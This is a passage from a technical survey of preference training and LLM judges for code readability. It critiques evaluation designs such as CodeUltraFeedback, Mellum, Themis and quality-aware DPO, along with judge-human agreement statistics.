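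The 500 reserved instructions, 100 for each criterion, became a benchmark called CODAL-Bench, which a later version of the paper calls CodeUltraFeedback-Bench. The judge reads the instruction, a reference answer by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the answer to be scored, then writes a short rationale followed by a rating from 1 to 10. For readability, the prompt repeats word for word the four questions that GPT-3.5 answered when it labeled the training data.

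When GPT-3.5 judged the responses using its own answers as references, SFT followed by DPO raised the scores on all five criteria. The gains were statistically significant for readability, style, explanation and efficiency, but not for instruction following. The efficiency score rose from 6.16 to 7.89, compared with 6.93 for WizardCoder-33B, a model almost five times as large. DPO alone gave significant gains on the same four criteria. Imitating GPT-4's answers through SFT alone was enough to raise the readability score significantly, but not the other four.

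The averages over all five criteria depend heavily on the judge:

| Model | GPT-3.5 judge, GPT-3.5 reference | GPT-3.5 judge, GPT-4 reference | GPT-4 judge, GPT-4 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 6.00 | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| with SFT | 6.51 | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| with DPO | 7.15 | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| with SFT and DPO | 7.36 | 7.08 | 5.85 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 6.49 | 5.84 | 5.36 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 6.85 | 6.26 | 6.75 |
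| GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | 7.18 | 7.35 |

The abstract of the journal version gives the average improvement as 22.7% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 29.7% with GPT-4. The preprint's scores give the same percentages, but with GPT-3.5 as the judge in both cases. The score rises 22.7% in one case, from 6.00 to 7.36, and 29.7% in the other, from 5.46 to 7.08, where GPT-4 supplied only the reference answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the score rises 23.9%, from 4.72 to 5.85. The most likely explanation is that the abstract lists the model that wrote the reference answers as the judge.

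### The judge that labeled the data also marked the test

The mix-up matters because GPT-3.5 labeled the training pairs, so higher scores from GPT-3.5 may only show that the model learned to write what GPT-3.5 rates highly. GPT-4's scores are the study's closest thing to an independent measure of how training on the preference data changed the responses.

By that measure, DPO did very little. The last two columns use the same references and differ only in the judge. Adding DPO after SFT raised the average by 1.25 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but by only 0.01 with GPT-4. DPO without SFT did somewhat better, gaining 1.33 points with GPT-3.5 and 0.36 with GPT-4, so part of the improvement also appeared with GPT-4 as the judge. But nearly all of the 23.9% gain in GPT-4's scores was already present after SFT, before the model had seen any preference pairs.

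GPT-4 isn't a neutral judge either, because it wrote both the references and the answers that the model imitated during SFT. With the same references, SFT alone raised the scores GPT-4 gave by 1.12 points but those GPT-3.5 gave by only 0.37. Each judge's scores rose most after the stage for which it had supplied the data. This pattern is consistent with a model learning the preferences of whichever system supplies its training data. Determining how much of either gain was real would require a third judge or developers.

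The choice of judge also changes how the trained model compares with other models. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and GPT-4's references, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scores 7.08, close to GPT-3.5's own 7.18, and beats WizardCoder-33B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap between the trained model and GPT-3.5 is 1.5 points, and WizardCoder-33B leads the trained model by 0.9. The journal abstract claims only that the trained model surpasses the larger CodeLlama models, which is true with either judge.

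There is some evidence that GPT-3.5 does not simply prefer its own writing. With its own answers as references, it gave GPT-4-Turbo's answers an average of 8.28, the highest score in the study. The GPT-4 figures are also averages over five criteria, so a loss on another criterion could hide a gain on readability. But the significant gain on readability comes from GPT-3.5's scores, and GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels and the reference answers.

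A second reason for doubt is that the best responses in the training data tend to be slightly longer than the worst. Weyssow and colleagues regard the wide range of lengths in both groups as protection against a bias toward long answers, though they acknowledge that judges may favor verbose responses. But DPO can still learn from the difference in average length, which a wide range doesn't remove. Two of the criteria are also likely to favor longer answers, because they reward deep explanations and comprehensive comments. A fairer test would compare answers of similar length, or have the judge rescore the code with the comments removed.

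Two team members also rated 100 answers to see whether they agreed with the judges. All of those answers came from the model after SFT and DPO, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have found the code any less readable before training.

### The cost in correctness

The journal abstract also reports that the trained model got better at writing correct code, although nobody had trained it for that. The test was HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems with many more unit tests than the original HumanEval. The share of problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose by 10.5% in relative terms, and the share that it solved at least once in ten attempts rose by 26.6%. The separate stages look different:

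| Version of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | Solved on first attempt (%) | Solved within ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.2 | 54.9 |
| with SFT | 45.6 | 79.3 |
| with DPO | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| with SFT and DPO | 36.7 | 69.5 |

SFT alone improved first-attempt results by 12.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 37%. Adding DPO after SFT removed 8.9 of those points, which the preprint calls a slight reduction, though it is most of the improvement. DPO without SFT helped the original model a little on the first attempt and a lot within ten attempts, so preference training lowered first-attempt results only when it followed SFT.

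GPT-3.5's weakness as a judge of correctness is a plausible cause. The researchers had both judges rate the trained model's HumanEval+ solutions, using a prompt that asked about correctness and included the unit tests. GPT-4 rated passing solutions clearly higher than failing ones, while GPT-3.5 rated the two groups nearly the same. When such a judge labels pairs for readability or style without any tests, a wrong answer with tidy comments can easily beat a correct one. Using only pairs in which both responses pass the tests would prevent this. It would also make each pair a cleaner example of readability or style, because correctness could no longer explain the preference.

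These gains started from a low base. By comparison, *Every Sample Matters* (2025), by Ant Group's CodeFuse and Ling team, reports that Ling-Coder-Lite, a small coding model the company released in March 2025, solves 86.0% of HumanEval+ problems on its first attempt. A model that already writes correct and well-commented code has much less to learn from pairs in which GPT-3.5 preferred the response with better documentation.

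### Mellum: preference training against verbose code

*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial product in which readability was an explicit reason for preference training. Mellum is a family of 4-billion-parameter models from JetBrains, which makes code editors. As a developer types, the model reads the code before and after the cursor, along with relevant pieces of other files, and suggests the next few lines to fill the gap.

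JetBrains first trained the model on 4 trillion tokens of code and text, then used SFT to teach it to fill realistic gaps in code, such as the body of a function or a loop. The resulting model used context well but still tended to write verbose code that was hard to read. Sometimes it filled an empty method with a stub that only raised a "not implemented" error, which is valid code but not a useful completion.

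The team built a DPO dataset to correct both faults. It had the model complete the same gap several times at different temperatures (settings for how random the output is), and a judge scored the completions and sorted them into good and bad. Unlike CodeUltraFeedback's pairs, these come from the model being trained, as Rafailov and colleagues assume in their derivation of DPO. Both completions in a pair therefore reflect the same general ability and habits, so the judge's label is more likely to identify a specific difference, such as an unnecessary block or a stub.

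Pavlichenko and colleagues don't publish the judge's rubric or prompt, so a reader can't tell how much readability counted relative to usefulness. They also don't name the judge model or give the number of pairs. Alongside the DPO stage, they made the prompts and target completions more realistic and used a parser to cut long completions into shorter pieces with a better style. If completions became shorter afterwards, the parser may be part of the reason.

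### What JetBrains measured afterwards

The main test was the company's own benchmark, JetComplete. It removes a piece of code from an open-source file that was not in the training set and compares the model's completion with what the developer had written. The other tests were public benchmarks. These are the results for the version of Mellum that covers many programming languages:

| Measure | What it compares or tests | After SFT | After DPO |
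|---|---|---|---|
| JetComplete, exact match (%) | Completion identical to the developer's code | 30.36 | 42.65 |
| JetComplete, chrF++ | Overlap in short sequences of characters and words | 74.22 | 73.64 |
| JetComplete, KK score | Share of lines that match before the first mismatch | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| SAFIM (%) | Completed code runs correctly | 52.86 | 52.17 |
| HumanEval-Infilling (%) | Completed code passes its tests | 55.94 | 53.76 |
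| RepoBench-C, exact match (%) | Next line identical to the original | 28.53 | 24.43 |
| RepoBench-C, edit similarity | Closeness of the next line to the original | 65.13 | 57.70 |

The base model wrote about 16 lines per completion on average, and the fine-tuned models wrote 7 or 8. DPO brought the average closer to the length of the original code.

None of these results measures readability. No analyzer checked the completions, and no judge or developer compared their clarity before and after DPO. Pavlichenko and colleagues still cite the results as evidence that the model now produces more compact and readable code. The line counts support the claim that the code is more compact, but the evidence that it is more readable is indirect at best.

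The best indirect evidence is that exact matches with the developers' code rose by 12 percentage points. JetBrains had filtered the benchmark with a judge that removed placeholders, broken code and anti-patterns, so the developers' code was probably decent, and a completion identical to it is just as readable. JetBrains also didn't use exact matches to label the pairs, which makes this measure more independent than any in the CodeUltraFeedback results.

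But a model can gain exact matches just by stopping in the right place. Suppose a developer wrote two lines, and before DPO the model wrote the same two lines followed by three unnecessary ones. That completion fails the exact-match test. If the model learns to stop after the second line, its completion passes, although the two lines are no clearer than before.

The other figures fit this explanation. The chrF++ score, which measures overlap with the original text, fell slightly. RepoBench-C scores only the first line the model writes, so stopping sooner cannot help there, and both of its scores fell. The paper attributes the lack of gains on RepoBench-C to the benchmark's format and its need for longer contexts than Mellum can process. Those conditions could explain low scores, but they were the same before DPO, so they cannot explain why the scores fell.

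The KK score, which JetBrains designed for this purpose, needs similar care. It counts the lines of the completion that closely resemble some line of the original, stops at the first one that does not, and divides by the length of the completion. A four-line completion whose third line resembles nothing in the original gets 0.5. If the model had stopped after two lines, it would have got 1, even if the developer's version had ten, so a shorter completion can score higher by leaving things out. The score agreed better than exact match with the team's own ratings of how useful completions were, but usefulness to someone typing is again different from readability.

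JetBrains also has data on how often real users accept its suggestions. For Python, users accepted 34% of suggestions from a cloud model similar to the published Mellum and 26% from a much smaller model that runs on their own computers. For Go, they accepted 38% from the cloud model and 42% from the local one. These figures compare two products of very different sizes, so they don't show what DPO contributed. A trial that gave some users the model before DPO and others the model after it would have been more useful, though a developer may still accept a suggestion because it saves typing and later find it awkward to read.

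Stopping at the right point is an improvement, and it leaves less surplus code to read. But it falls short of the team's goals, which included fixing code that was hard to read as well as code that was too long.

### Ling-Coder-Lite: preference without a readability criterion

Most preference training for code doesn't target a particular quality, and Ling-Coder-Lite is a well-documented example. Its DPO stage used 1.4 million pairs, about 150 times as many as CodeUltraFeedback supplied. Hundreds of thousands of these pairs concern code, and the rest concern mathematics and general language.

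Ant Group's team took code pairs from public preference datasets and made more. A language model wrote questions from random snippets of public code, and several models, including Ling-Coder-Lite after SFT, answered each one. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a general-purpose reward model, then ranked the answers. The team dropped any question whose best answer scored below a threshold, and its experiments showed that this filter was crucial to data quality.

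Under CodeUltraFeedback's rule, the best of four responses becomes the preferred response even when all four are poor, and DPO then makes it more likely relative to the rejected one. The filter's threshold removes such cases as long as scores for different questions are comparable, which training a scorer on preference pairs does not guarantee. The filter may therefore have removed some questions with good answers because answers to those questions tend to score low.

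*Every Sample Matters* states no criterion for readability, style or maintainability at this stage. A general reward model may well favor clear code, because the people whose preferences it learned from probably did. But it may just as well favor long explanations around the code or a confident tone, and the ranking does not show which of these decided a pair. The team came closest to a readability criterion in pretraining, when it selected files partly by their share of comment lines and a classifier's quality score.

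The Ling-Coder-Lite team observed that DPO significantly improved open-ended generation and left performance on standard benchmarks about the same. Its 12 benchmarks test whether a model can write correct programs, repair bugs, predict what code will output and query databases. None of them measures readability, so they can't show whether the preference pairs made the model's code easier to read.

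## Taking preference pairs from commits and repaired code

In most CodeUltraFeedback pairs, the two answers come from different models and differ in many ways at once. A cleaner pair consists of one piece of code and an edited version of it. Pylint reports a fault called R1705 in this function, an unnecessary `else` after a `return`:

```python
def status(invoice, today):
    if invoice["due"] < today:
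        return "overdue"
    else:
        return "open"
```

This is the function after a repair:

```python
def status(invoice, today):
    if invoice["due"] < today:
        return "overdue"
    return "open"
```

Both versions behave identically and share nearly all their text, so a model can learn little from the pair except to leave out the `else`. Some developers prefer the symmetry of the first version, so that lesson may not be worth teaching. Such pairs can come from a project's history, where a developer has already made the edit, or from a model that repairs a known fault.

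### Why use commits at all

A raw commit lacks a task for the two versions of the code to answer, and its change may be trivial. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, used Llama3-70B-Instruct to turn commits into preference pairs. For each commit, the model explained the change and assessed whether it was meaningful. It then wrote an instruction and a criterion on which the newer version was better, and rewrote both versions to emphasize the change. This produced 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits.

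The filter therefore removed only 8% of the commits, which seems lenient. The training code is also a model's rewrite of the developer's code, so the developer determines little beyond which version is better.

Liu and colleagues made another 41,595 pairs without commits. A small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, answered coding instructions, and the 70B model reviewed the answers and revised the 82% it judged to need improvement. The team removed the comments from these pairs because a model's comments can make faulty code seem correct. But comments are also part of what makes code readable, and CodeUltraFeedback's readability prompt rewards them.

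Developers could label pairs directly, but this takes a lot of time. In the same study, eighteen developers compared pairs of programs, with three developers on each pair. Each developer took 7.8 minutes per comparison on average, or 23.4 person-minutes per pair. At that rate, labeling the 20,641 commit pairs would take about 8,000 person-hours.

The developers' combined votes also left between 15% and 40% of the pairs with a known answer unsolved, depending on whether the question concerned correctness, speed or security. They did better than models on correctness but not on speed or security. In a separate test of general preference, the developers chose which of two answers they would use. The researchers started from 309 tasks and kept the 145 pairs on which the three developers' choices did not conflict. None of these questions was specifically about readability, so the study doesn't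 show how well developers judge it.

### How Themis mines commits

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, May 2026) is the largest effort of this kind. Its release includes more than 350,000 preference pairs for code, a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, and six reward models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. All cover eight programming languages and five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion for readability and maintainability.

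The team kept the developers' code as it was and put its effort into choosing the commits:

1. Search GitHub's public archive for commits that change a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. Have language models suggest search terms for each criterion, and train a small classifier on the commits that match. The terms for readability and maintainability include "dead code", "reduce nest" and "style guide".
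3. Keep commits that a reasonably active project merged and did not later revert, as a sign that other developers accepted the change.
4. Have several language models read the old file, the new file and the commit message, and score from 1 to 5 how far the change improves the criterion and how specific it is to that criterion. Discard changes with several purposes or no clear one.
5. Have a language model write a task that either version could plausibly answer.

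A developer's edit therefore determines which version is labeled as preferred, while language models judge whether that version is more readable. The models' input includes the commit message and shows which version is newer. Their instructions warn that the message may be wrong, but a message like "simplify parser" could still influence their scores. A stricter check would hide the message and show the two versions in random order.

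The scale also leaves room for mixed changes. A 4 allows occasional unrelated edits, and even a 5 allows a minimal amount.

Commits supply 126,586 of the pairs, a little over a third, split among the five criteria. Another 77,153 pairs come from a code-search dataset, where the preferred code is a relevant search result and the rejected code is a near miss. About 55,000 others match a correct answer with a copy into which a model has inserted bugs. The total of 350,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much the dataset can teach about readability.

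### Recognizing readable code

Paul and colleagues tested about 50 reward models on the benchmark. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the preferred version higher, so guessing would get 50%. The table gives the percentage of pairs that some of the models got right.

| Reward model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 65.8 |
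| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 75.5 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 87.6 |

Among the earlier models, Nemotron was the most accurate on correctness and Athene the most accurate on readability. AceCodeRM, a reward model built for code, did slightly worse than guessing on readability. The smallest Themis model beat all of them on readability, though it has less than a hundredth of Athene's parameters. Athene's accuracy was 12 points lower on readability than on correctness, and the largest Themis model's was 7 points lower.

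These readability scores come mostly from pairs much like the training data. Of the benchmark's 1,499 readability pairs, 1,371 were mined the same way as the training pairs, with the same kind of search terms, classifiers and scoring prompt. They come from different projects and later years, so the models had not seen them. Themis-RM-32B scored 90.2% on these pairs.

The other 128 pairs come from NoFunEval, an older benchmark of maintainability fixes in Python, verified with the analyzer CodeQL. Themis-RM-32B scored 59.4% on these pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points either way, so this score is only just distinguishable from guessing. Using a larger model didn't help, since the 0.6B version scored 65.6%. Athene scored 53.9%, so the pairs are not hard only for Themis. Still, the drop of 31 points suggests that Themis has partly learned what its own filter selects,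 and that this differs from maintainability as an analyzer measures it.

### Do the criteria interfere with each other?

A reward model that learns five criteria at once might get worse at one while learning another. To prevent this, Paul and colleagues put the criterion in the prompt. About two-thirds of the training examples name a single criterion, 20% list all five and 15% name none. The team then trained variants of the 8B model to test the effect.

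| Variant of Themis-RM-8B | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, prompt names one criterion | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| Same model, prompt lists all criteria | 90.9 | 82.5 |
| No criteria in the training prompts | 90.6 | 82.1 |
| Correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 62.3 |
| Readability pairs only | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Merger of five single-criterion models | 83.6 | 62.4 |

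Training on all five criteria raised the readability score by 15 points over training on readability pairs alone, and the correctness score by 1.5 points over training on correctness pairs alone. Some of this improvement may come from the larger amount of data. Naming the criterion added about 4 points on readability and 1 point on correctness, so it matters more for readability, which is harder to recognize.

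In the table, the model trained only on readability pairs scored higher on correctness (76.6%) than on readability (71.1%), which raises doubts about the readability labels. Part of its skill at correctness must come from the underlying language model and from a first stage of training on 110,000 general preferences. But Paul and colleagues point out that improvements in other qualities often coincide with changes in what the code does. If many readability commits also fix something, a reward model can get those pairs right by recognizing the fix.

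### Tests of ranking, not of training

Paul and colleagues tested Themis but did not use it to train a model that writes code. They measured how well it ranks 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems, and whether it can still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones after edits meant to fool a judge. The 32B model was right on 81% to 83% of the edited pairs, the best result of any model in that test. Both tests concern correctness, so they don't show whether a coding model could raise its readability score by adding a docstring to every function or splitting its code into many tiny helpers.

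The results therefore show that a reward model can recognize many of developers' clean-ups, but they do not show whether training on its scores would produce cleaner code.

### Repairing one fault at a time

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning*, trained coding models on preference pairs made by repairing code. (This is a different team from FrontierCode's.) They took 5,000 programming tasks from the training half of APPS, a public collection of coding problems, and had the model they wanted to improve write 100 solutions to each. They kept only the solutions that passed every test.

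Next the team ran three analyzers, Pylint, Flake8 and SonarQube, which had 527 rules between them after they removed duplicates. When a solution broke a rule, the team told GPT-4 to repair the fault by changing only the statements the analyzer had flagged. They then reran the tests and the analyzers, and kept the repair only if the fault was gone and the code still passed the tests.

This produced 3,106 pairs covering 164 kinds of fault. The repair changed fewer than a tenth of the tokens in 63% of the pairs, and more than half in only 5%. The rejected code is also the model's own output, so the pairs address faults that the model actually produces.

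### Giving the edited tokens more weight

DPO gives every token in a response the same weight. In the `status` pair, though, nearly all the tokens are the same in both versions and tell the model nothing about the fault. Lu and colleagues therefore give extra weight to tokens in the edited lines, especially where the model still favors the faulty version. For the token at position $i$ in the repaired code, the weight is

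$$w_i^{+}=1+\min\!\left(2,\;\frac{P(y_i^{-})}{P(y_i^{+})+\varepsilon}\right)$$

$y_i^{+}$ is the token in the repaired version, and $y_i^{-}$ is the token at the same position in the faulty one. $P$ is the probability the model currently gives each token, given the task and the repaired code up to that point. The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

In the `status` pair, the versions first differ on the line after `return "overdue"`, where the faulty one has `else` and the repaired one has `return`. If the model gives `else` a probability of 0.45 and `return` 0.30, the ratio is 1.5 and `return` gets a weight of 2.5. If training later changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.80, the weight falls to 1.06. The weight cannot exceed 3, and tokens outside the edited lines always have a weight of 1.

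The method scores each version by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each multiplied by the token's weight. A loss similar to Bradley–Terry then trains the model to score the repaired version above the faulty one. A second loss term trains the model to reproduce the repaired code, and a third penalizes it for diverging from the original model on unedited tokens.

Removing only the comparison between versions lowered the quality score of DeepSeek-Coder, one of the two 7B models in the study, by 21 to 37 percentage points. Removing only the token weights lowered it by 2 to 3 points on two benchmarks and by 13 on the third. The pairs therefore affected quality more than the token weights did. Removing only the penalty for drifting reduced correctness, with the share of CodeContests competition problems that the model solved within five attempts falling from 17.7% to 8.9%.

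### The 75.7% gain

The quality score is 1 divided by one more than the number of faults that the analyzers report, with the most serious kind counting as five. A program with no reported faults scores 100%, and one with three ordinary faults scores 25%. These are the results for the other model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on MBPP-sanitized, a set of short Python problems:

| Training | Quality score (%) | Programs with no reported fault (%) | Solved within five attempts (%) |
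|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 18.5 | 70.8 |
| SFT on the repaired code | 45.9 | 2.1 | 71.2 |
| DPO | 62.9 | 49.0 | 68.2 |
| Full method | 79.4 | 64.6 | 72.1 |

The rise from 45.2% to 79.4% is the 75.7% relative gain quoted in the paper's abstract. The relative gains on CodeContests were larger, with both models' scores at least doubling. Correctness stayed about the same or improved, except for a half-point drop for Qwen2.5-Coder on one benchmark.

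Shorter programs give analyzers less code to flag, so Lu and colleagues also compared the length of DeepSeek-Coder's correct solutions before and after training. On the MBPP problems, the average was 86 tokens both times, while the quality score rose from 46% to 70%. On CodeContests, the solutions got about 12% shorter, but length can't explain the result on the other benchmarks.

The more serious problem is that the same 527 rules selected the training pairs and marked the test. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether the model learned to avoid the targeted faults on new tasks. It clearly did. They did not hold back any rules or test with a fourth analyzer, so the score can't show whether the code improved in any way that the rules don't cover.

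### Eight people read the code

The team also used human evaluation, which is less common than it should be. Only 30% of the 56 peer-reviewed studies of training methods in Kadam's review did so.

Eight reviewers, four graduate students and four professional developers with more than five years of Python experience, compared 100 pairs of programs. One program in each pair came from the original DeepSeek-Coder and the other from the trained version. The reviewers didn't know which was which, and the order was random. On average, they judged the trained model's program higher quality in 78.9% of the pairs and the original's in 13.3%. They saw no clear difference in the other 7.9%.

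This is the best evidence so far that preference training improved code on an independent measure. It is stronger than the 75.7% gain because the reviewers had no part in making the training pairs. They could have noticed if the model had removed a warning by making the code more awkward, which the analyzers would have counted as an improvement. A model that had only learned to satisfy Pylint might have won about half the comparisons, but this one won nearly six for every one it lost.

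The measure isn't fully independent, though. The reviewers first had a refresher on coding standards, code smells (patterns that often point to deeper problems) and Python's official style guidance, and many of the 527 rules enforce the same standards. Reviewers who had just read about deep nesting would be more likely to notice it and mark it down, so the refresher probably moved their judgments closer to the analyzers'. Comparing them with a second group that had no refresher would have shown how large this effect was.

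The programs also only had to run, not pass their tests. On two of the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks, the trained model solves fewer than a fifth of the problems even with five attempts, so many of the programs the reviewers read were probably wrong. It is slightly odd to ask which of two wrong programs is better written. And if only one program was correct, a reviewer may have preferred it for being correct.

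Lu and colleagues also report, as a sign of consistency, that reviewers agreed with the majority 82.9% of the time. Agreement would have been close to 79% even if each reviewer had picked the trained model's program at random 78.9% of the time, because the majority would nearly always have favored that program. The figure supports the overall preference but provides little evidence about whether the reviewers agreed on the exceptions.

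The study covers one 7B model and short, self-contained problems. The reviewers judged the code but did not have to change it, so the result is evidence about readability more than maintainability.

### Imitation or comparison?

SFT on the repaired code barely changed Qwen2.5-Coder's quality score, while DPO raised it by nearly 18 points. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, July 2025) found almost the reverse when it compared SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO on six models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

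Their pairs also came from APPS, but they matched separate solutions to the same problem instead of repairing one. They collected 120,833 correct solutions from people and from three larger models. For code smells, they paired a solution that Pylint flagged with one that it did not. For complexity, they paired the solutions with the most and the fewest paths, as counted by Radon. For conciseness, they paired the longest and the shortest solutions.

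They then tested the models on 500 other problems and measured what percentage of the correct solutions met each criterion. A solution met the complexity criterion if it was simpler than one that comes with APPS, and the conciseness criterion if it was shorter. The table gives the average over the six models.

| Correct solutions that are | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
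| Free of code smells | 81 | 93 | 81 | 92 |
| Simpler than the APPS solution | 29 | 98 | 56 | 98 |
| Shorter than the APPS solution | 47 | 93 | 52 | 96 |

Yin and colleagues predicted that SFT would be enough for code smells, because a solution without any smells can't be improved further. They expected DPO to add something for complexity and conciseness, where a better solution might always exist. The results support these predictions for smells and conciseness, but hardly for complexity. Five of the six models found a correct, simpler solution within five attempts on more problems after SFT alone than after SFT followed by DPO.

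The team also tracked probabilities during DPO on pairs for correctness and for speed. The preferred response became less likely as training went on, even when SFT came first. This is the case in which both log ratios fall while the loss still improves, and it may be one reason DPO alone achieved so little.

The two studies probably disagree mostly because their pairs differ. The preferred solutions in Yin and colleagues' smell pairs have no smells, and many come from people or stronger models, so a model can learn a cleaner style by copying them. Lu and colleagues' repaired solutions are the model's own code with one fault removed, and may still contain other faults. Copying them mostly teaches the model to write as it already does and may reinforce the remaining faults, which would fit the fall in fault-free programs from 18.5% to 2.1%. Only the comparison between the two versions isolates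 the fault, so pairs that differ in one detail are better suited to training on the comparison than to SFT, which suits examples that are good throughout.

Yin and colleagues used Pylint, Radon and the token count each to select training data and to measure the result, and they didn't ask anyone to read the code. Both findings therefore show only how the code scores on those tools. The token count is an especially doubtful proxy for readability, since the shortest solution to a competition problem may be short because it packs everything into one expression.

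### What goes wrong with the labels

Suppose a developer makes a commit with the message "Clean up overdue_total". It gives the parameters better names and also changes `<=` to `<`, so that invoices due today no longer count as overdue. The new version is better, but the pair is labeled as a readability improvement when part of the change may have been a bug fix. A reward model trained on many such pairs will partly learn to recognize correct code. Themis's filter should catch an obvious case like this one, but its scale allows small unrelated edits, and even a one-character edit can change what a program does.

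A commit may also be an improvement only by its own project's conventions. One team might rename everything from `camelCase` to `snake_case` while another does the opposite. The model that writes tasks for Themis must not hint at either version of the code, so it can't mention the convention that justified the change. The reward model is then trained on contradictory labels without the context that would explain them, and will probably learn whichever convention is more common.

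Repairs avoid most of this. The faulty and repaired versions both pass the tests, and the analyzer confirms that the fault is gone. Passing the tests guarantees less than it might seem to, because APPS has relatively few tests for its training problems, which is why Yin and colleagues used the other half of the collection. But a repair that changes only a handful of tokens can change little else about the code.

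These pairs are weak evidence of readability because the label shows only that the repaired code no longer triggers one analyzer rule. To fix a function with too many branches, GPT-4 could move half of them into a helper called `process2`. The warning would disappear and the tests would pass, but a reader would have two confusing functions instead of one. Faults that no rule covers never become pairs. For example, an analyzer may accept a function called `get_total` that also deletes records. A developer misled by the name would rename it, and that change could become a pair in a dataset built from commits.

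Commits therefore cover more of what developers care about, but what each pair shows is less certain. A team that wanted both breadth and certainty could keep only commits where the project's tests pass before and after the change, which would remove many of the bug fixes. Developers could then read a sample to see how many of the remaining labels are right. At the 23.4 person-minutes per pair that Liu and colleagues measured, checking 200 pairs would take about 80 person-hours.

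## Checking the judge against developers

A team can check a judge much as it would check labels from commits, by having developers look at a sample. The sample should come from the kind of code the judge will score during training, and the team should draw it before anyone sees the judge's scores, so that nobody can leave out the awkward cases. Several developers then rate each program without knowing which model wrote it or what score the judge and the other developers gave it.

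The next step is to measure how much the developers agree with each other, because that limits how closely the judge can be expected to agree with them. *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, measures agreement between two human annotators on each aspect of quality, then between the judge and each annotator. A judge that agrees with developers about as well as they agree among themselves can stand in for one of them.

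Comparing a judge with developers is a poor test of the judge if the developers barely agree with each other. *VeeReview* (2026) had this problem with a tool for classifying pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by coding agents. The human raters reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.154, so when the tool disagreed with them, either could have been wrong.

### Correlation, kappa and close pairs

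Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. Neither shows whether a judge is more lenient than the developers, because a judge that gives every program one point more than they do still has a correlation of 1.

Cohen's kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and give the same verdict on 90. Chance alone would produce 82 matches, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The raters matched on 8 of the remaining 18, so kappa is 8/18, or 0.44.

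On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger differences. With quadratic weights it is

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference we would expect if those scores were paired at random.

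A judge can do well on this measure and still be harmful in training. Suppose that developers and a judge score two answers to each of three tasks:

| Task | Answer | Developers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 |

The average squared difference is 1, and chance would give 3.61, so the weighted kappa is 0.72. The correlation is also 0.72. Both are high because the judge, like the developers, scores the answers to task 1 high and the answers to task 3 low. But within every task, the judge gives the higher score to the answer that the developers liked less. DPO and GRPO both compare answers to the same task, so training with this judge would push the model toward the worse answer every time. Ordinary kappa, which counts only exact matches, is −0.29.

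The choice of weights can therefore change how good the agreement looks. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven methods of governing AI systems, and their ratings gave a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. A team that plans to train on a judge's scores should also report how often the judge and the developers prefer the same answer to a task, with a separate figure for answers that the developers rated similarly.

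### Weak agreement on CoReEval

Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested judges on 656 short pieces of code that people had already rated. Their benchmark, CoReEval, has 421 pieces in Java, 118 in Python and 117 in CUDA, a language for programming graphics cards. The ratings come from three older datasets. The first is Buse and Weimer's. The second, rated by more than 5,000 developers, contains all the Python and CUDA code. In the third, nine students rated each of 200 Java methods.

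The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek Chat and six small models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They scored the code from 0 to 20 and gave a short reason for each score. Across the different prompts and settings, they produced 1.4 million judgments.

| | Java | Python | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between judges and people | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Code that people rated readable (%) | 49 | 55 | 16 |
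| Code that judges rated readable (%) | 68 | 71 | 49 |
| Code that people rated unreadable (%) | 6 | 2 | 31 |

On Java, the judges' scores have a correlation of 0.25 with people's ratings, so they account for only about 6% of the variation in those ratings, though Ouédraogo and colleagues call the result moderate. An older statistical model based on 104 measurable features of the code reached 0.31 on Java, but it may have had an advantage because it seems to have been trained on some of the same data.

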